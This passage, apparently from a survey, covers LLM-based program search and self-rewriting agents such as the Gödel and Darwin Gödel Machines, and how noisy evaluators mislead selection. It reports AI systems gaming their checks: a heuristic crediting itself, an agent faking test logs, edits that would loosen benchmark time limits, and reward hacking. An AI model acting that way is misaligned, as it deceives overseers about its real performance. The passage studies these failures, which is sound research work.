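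*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this directly. It starts by asking a model for several programs that differ as much as possible, and keeps even the weak ones. Its archive has one cell for each kind of program, so a near-copy of an existing program either replaces it or is discarded. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. Occasionally, LEVI gives a larger model good programs from different cells and asks for one unlike any of them.

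LEVI beat the best published result on six of seven problems in computer systems. Running it cost $4.50 on most of them, compared with $15 to $30 for the earlier systems, which used much stronger models. Tanveer also ran LEVI and its rivals with the same small model and 750 tests each. On a problem about ordering database transactions, LEVI scored 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. Without the varied starting programs, LEVI's score on this problem fell by about 5 points, and LEVI barely improved on the original program for a cloud-scheduling problem.

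The larger model was necessary on some problems but not others. On the transaction problem, LEVI scored slightly higher without it, 67.4 against 64.7 for the same money. On a problem about balancing work across processors, the small model alone got stuck at 57.2, while the full system reached 63.9. If a large model's edit costs 20 times as much as a small model's and is five times as likely to help, the small model delivers four times as many improvements per dollar. But that doesn't help if the small model never produces the change the problem needs.

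LEVI can also save money on testing. Selection depends only on which candidate is better, so a small set of tests is enough if it ranks candidates in nearly the same order as the full set. On four benchmarks for improving prompts, LEVI used such subsets for most of the search and averaged 62.0 to GEPA's 61.3, with less than half as many test runs. Tanveer acknowledges that cheap edits and selective testing work less well together when each test takes hours, because weaker models may need more attempts.

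In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) doubt that elaborate search is needed. In their simplest alternative, they sample many separate programs from a model and keep the best. In the second, they show the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring high scores. They gave each method, and the much more complex ShinkaEvolve, $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

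How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine, an inequality from analysis, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best bound in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

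These results seem to conflict with LEVI's, but both may have the same explanation. Asking for many separate programs produces varied starting points automatically, and LEVI's largest gain also came from varied starting points. Systems that begin with one program can use much of their budget searching for programs that differ from it. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, however, both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve at 402, while AlphaEvolve found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Some problems seem to need a long series of improvements, so varied starting points may not be enough.

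### Noisy tests and wasted edits

The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, as with POISE's 63 variants. If 50 candidates are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when using program search to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Every selected scaffold lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new questions, though those questions were probably also harder. All of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly led to a better choice, with about half the computation needed to test every candidate that thoroughly.

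In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four systems and five language models, to see how programs change during a search. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits from the starting program, so most of the search went into programs that contributed nothing to it. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted.

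The most common kind of edit changed numerical constants, such as a step size. Edits that changed the structure of the algorithm or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Changing constants doesn't require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard method, limited to 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's final score. In one case, the full run ended at 0.521, while tuning alone reached 0.886. It would make sense to use the language model for new structures and a standard tuning method for the constants.

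The runs also included programming contest problems, where a program can do well on the public tests and badly on the private ones that decide the result. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points. ShinkaEvolve's public score rose too, but its private rating fell by 1,610.

Some newer systems change parts of the search that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly leave unchanged. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) presents CostAda, which directs effort according to what each step cost and how much money is left. The paper also describes EvoX, which evolves its search strategy along with the programs, and TTT-Discover, which during the search trains the model that proposes programs. In all of these systems, people still choose the problem and write the evaluator.

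## Programs that rewrite themselves

Program search can also produce self-rewriting programs, which edit their own code and then use the edited version to make the next edit. AlphaEvolve edits scheduling rules and chip designs, but its own search code mostly stays as its programmers wrote it. Researchers tried self-rewriting programs long before language models could program, and the hard part was deciding which edits to keep.

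### EURISKO and the success-story algorithm

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University around 1980. It explored a subject by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Lenat's earlier program, AM, had a fixed set of heuristics for elementary mathematics and ran out of interesting ideas when it reached topics they didn't suit. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with separate entries for its conditions, actions and worth (a number that rose when the heuristic led to something useful), so one heuristic could edit another or itself.

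In 1981 Lenat won the national tournament of a space-combat game with a fleet that EURISKO had helped to design. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat weeded out unpromising ideas by hand between the program's overnight runs, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory. A weakness in the scoring let one new heuristic reach nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Heuristics could edit any safeguard that was itself written as a heuristic, so Lenat blocked them from changing a small part of the program.

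Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis applied evolutionary program search to itself, so that the programs that alter other programs also undergo alteration and selection. Ten years later, Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering published the success-story algorithm, for a learner that changes its own learning procedure during a single uninterrupted life. Such a learner can't go back and try the old and new versions from the same starting point, so the algorithm compares rates of reward over time. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. The changes stay only if

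$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again. Suppose a learner has collected 100 units of reward in 1,000 steps. It changed itself at step 400, when it had 25 units, and at step 800, when it had 90. It has averaged 0.10 units per step over its whole life, 0.125 since the first change and 0.05 since the second, so the algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first. Reward since a change includes whatever later changes added, so a change gets credit for making later improvements possible. It also gets credit if the environment becomes easier.

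### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced this record of past success with a proof about the future. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The utility function can be any goal that a formula can express, such as the expected sum of rewards $r$ over the rest of the machine's life, which ends at time $T$:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

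The initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine then works as follows:

1. The problem solver acts in the environment while the proof searcher looks for improvements.
2. The searcher runs many short programs. Each can write a piece of replacement code and build a proof about it, one step at a time. Every step has to be an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's own memory.
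3. After a new step, the machine can check whether the proof has reached a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep running the old code})$$

4. If it has, and time $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the old code might still find by searching further. Suppose the machine's expected reward is 90 if it never changes and 100 if it adopts a certain rewrite now. If continuing to search has an expected reward of 110, because a better rewrite is likely to turn up, the machine can't prove the inequality and keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes "globally optimal" because switching now has a higher expected reward than waiting for any alternative.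 The proof also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, which avoids the endless regress of outer loops.

This guarantee depends on the chosen axioms and utility function, and it does not cover how often the machine will rewrite itself. A machine that never finds a proof runs its original software forever. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore cannot make some useful changes, even in principle, because it cannot prove that they are useful.

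Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, mainly because few useful changes can be proved useful. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is almost certainly worth the short time it takes to install. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), consider a harder case, giving a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and what else is in the scaffold, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

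The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's version divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, so finding a program of $l$ instructions, drawn from $K$ kinds, can take about $K^l$ times as long as running it. For 30 instructions of 20 kinds, that is roughly $10^{39}$. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need more than 30 trillion years. The machine may replace this search with a faster one, but only after the original search has found the first proof. The design allows a different initial search, so better automated theorem provers would help, though they wouldn't supply the missing axioms.

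### Testing instead of proving

Language models made an easier substitute possible because they can write sensible edits to a program, which a benchmark can then test. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions of Schmidhuber's idea to the arrival of capable language-model agents. The substitute lacks the guarantee, because a benchmark covers only a sample of today's tasks and its scores are noisy. If an agent solves half of all tasks, its score on a sample of 60 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

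STOP, a system from 2023, begins with a short program called an improver. The improver $I$ takes a program $s$ and a scoring function $u$, asks a language model for better versions of $s$, and returns the one that scores highest. The improver's own score is the average score of the programs it returns over a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s)\big)$$

The improver is also a program with a scoring function, so it can work on itself:

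$$I_{t+1} = I_t(\hat{u}, I_t)$$

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists genetic algorithms and simulated annealing among the search strategies that STOP generated.

STOP improves a tool for improving programs, whereas two later systems edit a whole agent. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, Gödel Agent (2024) changes its own code in the computer's memory while it is running, which programmers call monkey patching. In SICA (2025), the agent that solves programming tasks also edits its own code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests each version on benchmarks, and the best version so far analyzes the archive of results and writes the next one. Always building on the best version can leave the system stuck if every possible next change makes that version worse.

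### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid this trap by keeping a growing archive of agents. The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays or overwrites files, but only whole files. A run tries to produce 80 new agents. Each attempt goes through these steps:

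1. *Selection.* The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. *Diagnosis.* OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed, including the benchmark's private tests. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a software engineer would describe a feature request.
3. *Editing.* The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
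4. *Testing.* The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. *Storage.* The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable.

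For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents the search has used less. An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

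In the SWE-bench run, scores along the line of descent that led to the best agent twice fell below a parent's score before recovering. The edits were ordinary engineering. They let the file tool show a range of lines and replace a single passage, and they made the workflow try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

### Scores, cost and transfer

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and ran the agents on OpenAI's o3-mini during testing. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the difference between 38.0% and 30.7% probably comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores. The 50.0% on SWE-bench is not corrected for this effect, because it was measured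 on the same tasks used in the search.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 child agents could still edit code, so testing them on their first 60 tasks accounts for roughly $14,000 of the total.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
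|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion, because its agents could become better programmers while the editor stayed the same. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, which suggests that better agents made better edits. Their edits also did less damage, as 51.3% of their children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. However, the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the restricted one, and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes the lead on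 Polyglot harder to attribute to chance.

The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score, and it raised other language models' scores on SWE-bench. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench against the first agent's 20.0%. On Polyglot, it scored 33.3% against 32.0% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, and 36.8% against 35.6% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count the two Claude results as evidence of generality, but each gain amounts to about three tasks out of 225.

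The system could not change some of the parts that shaped its progress, namely the rule for choosing parents, the archive and the instructions for diagnosis, all of which people had written. Testing also rewards whatever passes, even if the agent cheats. In a separate experiment, an agent faked its test logs.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents that are better at programming also produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often not the case. An agent might score well because its code has many special cases, which also make it hard to extend, while an agent with simpler code and a lower score might produce better descendants.

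Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, it adds up the tasks solved ($n_s^C$) and failed ($n_f^C$) across the clade, then draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The constant $\kappa$ controls how widely the draws vary. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 60, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its descendants 33 of 60. A's own score is higher, but B's clade, meaning B and its descendants together, has solved 52.5% of its tasks and A's clade only 40%, so the system usually picks B. Draws vary widely for a clade with few results, which gives new agents a chance of being picked.

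The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that looks poor. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a theorem by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true potential of every clade could imitate a Gödel machine. In a real run, the machine can only estimate that potential from a few descendants.

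Fu and colleagues list scores on the full Polyglot benchmark for agents using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model: 20.0% for the first agent, 25.1% for SICA, 27.1% for Darwin and 30.5% for Huxley. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also evolved an agent with GPT-5 mini, then ran it on the larger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

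### An improvement procedure that can edit itself

Coding is a special case, because editing an agent is a coding task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent doesn't get better at editing its own code by getting better at writing poetry. They put two parts into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent also does the diagnosis, which was handled by fixed instructions in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

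This freedom brought no advantage on Polyglot. The hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, while the Darwin system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers then tried two other tasks together, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents' accuracy on the paper task rose from 0% to 71.0%, while the original Darwin system stayed at 0%. The zero is misleading because the first agent never gave its answer in the required format. With instructions rewritten by hand for the new tasks, the Darwin system reached 59.0%. The hyperagents' lead over that version was not statistically significant on either task.

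The more interesting experiment tests whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs and had them build graders for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to them. Each meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 attempts. The measure was the gain in test accuracy of the best grader over the starting one:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
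|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This comparison used the same starting task agent and the same number of attempts but a different improver, which is close to the controlled test that a claim of recursive self-improvement needs. The evolved meta agents had written a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for recording what had worked. One memory entry recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and included a plan to correct this.

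The size of the gain is easy to overstate, though, because the starting grader again scored zero for using the wrong format, and a meta agent that fixed the format gained a great deal at once. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and gave them 200 attempts, those from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those starting afresh reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Experience from the earlier tasks clearly gave the system a head start, but it hasn't been shown to raise the level the system finally reaches.

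### Better evidence for each edit

The Darwin and Huxley systems base each edit on a diagnosis of one failed attempt by one agent, which makes it hard to tell a general weakness from a one-off failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu, Liu and colleagues built on Huxley's search, adds two comparisons. It compares the same agent's attempts at different tasks to find recurring mistakes, and it compares the agent's attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from a different line of descent. The editing agent works out what the other agent did differently and adapts its own code accordingly, rather than copying the other agent's code.

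Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. Editing one of the eight at random has a one in eight chance of hitting the fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only two parts with the first, the fault must be in one of those two, and editing one of them at random has a one in two chance of hitting it. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for a simplified model in which each part is either right or wrong.

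Liu, Liu and colleagues gave Mendel and Huxley the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 test attempts each. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, Huxley raised the first agent's score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. Mendel's score fell to 79.7% without the comparison across tasks and to 74.6% without the comparison across lines of descent. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the first agent scored 68.3%, Huxley reached 73.3% and Mendel 78.3%, only three more tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so the Polyglot result is promising but doesn't yet establish how large Mendel's advantage usually is.

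SIFT, the system by Fu and colleagues, tackles the cost of testing instead. A test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6 and takes 2.6 hours of processor time. SIFT first has a language model read the code of two agents and choose the better one, which costs about 4 cents and takes about 15 seconds. Each new agent goes through up to ten such comparisons. SIFT then fits a strength $\theta_i$ to every agent, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

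$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

An agent with twice another's strength should win two comparisons out of three. SIFT tests the most promising agents first, and it can start work on a promising agent's children before that agent's benchmark results arrive.

With o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark for at most about $150, compared with Darwin's 30.7%. Three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, and a version without the judge scored 29.8%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT's usual setup scored 31.1%, about one task more than Huxley's 30.5%. In the best runs the judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the one the agents used, so some of the skill came from outside the system.

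The judge can also detect problems that a short test misses. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks in a command-line environment, the agent with the highest score during the search had a new checking step that was switched off by default. The judge detected this in the code and selected another agent. In three full tests, the judge's choice averaged 36.7%, while the top scorer from the search averaged 28.1%, slightly below the first agent. Some proposed edits would have loosened the benchmark's time limits, and Fu and colleagues had to block them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) also evolves a reviewer along with the agents.

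### Merging edits without running the benchmark

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark tasks from the self-improvement loop. In each generation, their system, ELITE, reads the current agent's code, proposes seven different improvements and builds each one separately from that same parent. Simple automatic checks then discard versions that don't compile, lack a required function or change files they shouldn't. A language model reads the surviving versions, works out which improvements fit together, and writes a single new agent that combines them. If the new agent passes a slightly stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent.

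In one generation, a version of the command tool reported whether a command had failed but hung when the command printed a lot of output. Another version handled long output but didn't report failure. The merged tool did both, whereas keeping only the better version would have lost one of these improvements. When the researchers gave the merged tool a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, it returned every line and the correct error code.

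Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with Darwin and Huxley, starting from the same agent and using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The main test was 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Darwin and Huxley used results on those 60 tasks to guide their search. All three then tried tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot without further changes. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, but the hours and costs for Darwin and Huxley come from a single run each:

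| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |

The scores on SWE-bench Pro don't support a ranking. ELITE's three runs ranged from 85.0% to 86.7%, Darwin's from 85.0% to 88.3% and Huxley's from 86.7% to 90.0%. The highest and lowest averages differ by less than two tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, Darwin reached 50.0%, Huxley 48.3% and ELITE 45.6%, but Darwin and Huxley had only one run each.

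The difference is clearer on the other two benchmarks, where every ELITE run with DeepSeek beat every Darwin and Huxley run. Darwin and Huxley had gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere, which suggests that much of their gain was specific to those tasks. A single run of an ELITE variant also supports this. The variant tested the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best instead of merging them. It reached 91.7% on Pro but fell to 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot.

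ELITE still depends on its automatic checks. Without them, its average on Pro was 59.4%, slightly below where it began. The self-generated tasks that Pu and colleagues studied also needed a modest outside check to produce progress rather than collapse. ELITE's checks can't show whether an agent has become a better programmer, and two accepted updates in one run lowered the agent's score.

In that run, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more added only 5 points. Six of the seven separate versions in that first step scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so the first agent evidently had faults that were easy to find.

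### A better scaffold or a newer model

In all these experiments the weights stayed fixed and only the scaffold changed. The transfer tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues make it possible to compare a rewritten scaffold with a change of model, on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
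| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor made no real difference to the first agent. Rewriting the scaffold added 30 points, and doing both added 39.5. The newer model's extra ability helped only with the rewritten scaffold. This is plausible because the first agent's file tool required the model to write out an entire 2,000-line file to fix one line.

On Polyglot, however, changing the model raised the score slightly more than self-modification did. With o3-mini, 80 rounds of self-modification raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original agent scored 32.0% when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

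Newer models with a simple scaffold have since outscored these evolved scaffolds. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 73.0% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both using a scaffold with only a tool for running commands. The Darwin agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the 59.5% comes from a subset of the tasks and the newer models may have seen more of the benchmark in training.

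Scaffolds written by people have also improved performance. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the original SWE-bench when it simply received relevant files, and the SWE-agent scaffold raised this to about 12.5%. The best systems passed 50% on the Verified subset by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025, through better models and better scaffolds.

Recent models still gain from a rewritten scaffold, even when the original isn't deliberately crude. Ren, Rong and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Over ten rounds its score on the 60 Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and it gained 8 points on Verified and 6 on Polyglot. A scaffold evolved with a cheap model can also improve a better model's score. The Mendel scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench with a small Qwen model raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's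 score there from 45.0% to 75.0%.

Building a good scaffold from scratch seems harder than improving one. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), coding agents had to develop new agents for tasks such as science questions and software repair. On the reasoning tasks, only 5 of 39 combinations of model and scaffold beat the average of the human-built baselines, and 4 of those 5 used Claude models.

The agent's skill at editing also comes from the frozen model. A better file tool or memory helps the model use what it knows, but doesn't teach it to diagnose faults it couldn't otherwise recognise. Some researchers argue mathematically that fixed weights limit how far such systems can improve. The method isn't restricted to scaffolds, however. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent could rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they left this out because each trial would require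 training a new model.

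## How a system tells better from worse

A system that edits its scaffold, weights or training script needs a way to decide which edits to keep. The proposer-solver loop that Pu and colleagues studied made progress with a check on new tasks and collapsed without it. ELITE, the system that merges edits without running a benchmark, lost its whole gain when Ren, Rong and colleagues removed its automatic checks. The same model proposed the changes with and without the checks. A system with a poor evaluator still changes, and its own scores may rise, but it doesn't improve overall.

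### Five kinds of evaluator

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. The table follows their order from most to least reliable, except that they put reward models and AI judges on the same level:

| Evaluator | What a good score means | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of the proof is valid | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
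| Program tests | The program works on the tested inputs | It fails on other inputs |
| Reward model | People would probably prefer this answer | It overrates unfamiliar answers |
| AI judge | Another model approves of the answer | It favours certain styles |
| The system's own opinion | The model is confident or agrees with itself | It repeats its own mistakes |

A system with a proof checker can run for years without keeping an invalid proof. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they intended. In the proof-checking language Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly worded theorem can be true for a reason unrelated to the original question.

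Program tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs. A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900.

A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It works well on answers like those it learned from, but training a system to score highly on it favours any answer the reward model overrates. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that, as this training goes on, true quality rises for a while and then falls, although the reward model's score keeps going up.

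An AI judge is usually a general language model with instructions for grading. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. Repeating the judgement helps only with random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine judgements is right 98% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that affects every judgement, such as always favouring the longer answer.

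A system's own opinion of its work is the least reliable measure of quality. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which models failed to correct their errors even when told where they were, and others in which reflection strengthened a false belief. But a system can give an opinion on any task, including essays, which a proof checker can't grade.

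### Do gains follow the ranking?

Chen and colleagues find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to have the most reliable evaluators. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve scored programs by running them, while models that only criticised their own answers soon stopped improving. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Fast trials and plentiful training data could also explain the gains, since mathematics and programming have both as well as reliable evaluators.

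Experiments that keep the task fixed and change the evaluator are better evidence. In Pu and colleagues' loop, rewards based on real outputs worked better than rewards based on the solver's agreement with itself, but the difference was small once an outside check had removed the unsuitable tasks. A weak evaluator can be good enough if a stronger one has already filtered its inputs.

A higher place in the ranking also doesn't always mean a better choice. On Terminal-Bench, the AI judge in SIFT picked a better agent than the scores on a short test did. The ranking is mostly about consistent errors, and a score from a few tests can be very noisy even when the tests are sound.

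Chen and colleagues also point out that the ranking takes the goal as given. They cite physics simulations in which agents reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. Even a perfectly reliable check of the final answer would count those attempts as successes.

### Three ways a high score can mislead

A variant can score well by chance, by becoming good at one particular benchmark, or by raising the score without doing the work. The table shows what usually happens to its advantage on a second test:

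| Source of the high score | Same tasks again | New tasks, same scoring | New tasks, different scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Overfitting to a benchmark | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Reward hacking | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

Real gains often contain some of each, along with genuine improvement.

### The best of 80 equal variants

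Suppose a search produces 80 variants of an agent, and every one of them would solve exactly 60% of tasks in the long run. The search tests each variant on 60 tasks. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{60}} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3 percentage points, so about two thirds of the variants score within 6.3 points of 60%. But the search keeps the best variant, not a typical one. The highest of 80 such scores is about 2.4 standard errors above the average, which is about 15 points. The winner therefore appears to solve 75% of tasks, although it is no better than the other 79.

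Any one variant has about a 1.1% chance of scoring 75% or more. The chance that at least one of the 80 does is $1 - 0.989^{80}$, or about 59%.

The next table gives the average size of this error, in percentage points, for other searches among equal variants with a true score of 60%:

| Number of variants | 60 tasks each | 240 tasks each | 960 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 80 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
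| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Using four times as many tasks halves the error. These figures apply when every result is independent. If all the variants take the same test, and the same tasks are easy or impossible for all of them, their scores differ less and the error is smaller.

Fresh tasks reveal the problem because they had no influence on the choice. If the winner attempts 200 new tasks, its expected score is 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the apparent gain of 15 points will almost certainly vanish. But if a team then uses those tasks to choose again among all 80 variants, it needs another fresh set to measure the new winner.

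*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides its tasks into three sets. Agents can see results on the training set when they edit their code. The search uses the validation set to choose which agents to keep, and the test set stays unused until the search is over.

They also choose the final agent by a cautious estimate of its ability instead of its raw score. For an agent with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution

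$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

An agent that has solved three tasks out of three gets an estimate of 47%, while one that has solved 45 out of 60 gets about 65% and ranks higher despite its lower raw score. This protects against overrating variants with very few tests, but when all 80 variants have had the same number of tests, the luckiest still ranks first.

### Getting better at one benchmark

An overfitted agent really is better at the benchmark. Nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, the web framework Django. An agent with detailed instructions for running Django's tests would consistently score higher on the benchmark, but the instructions would be useless in a project that doesn't use Django.

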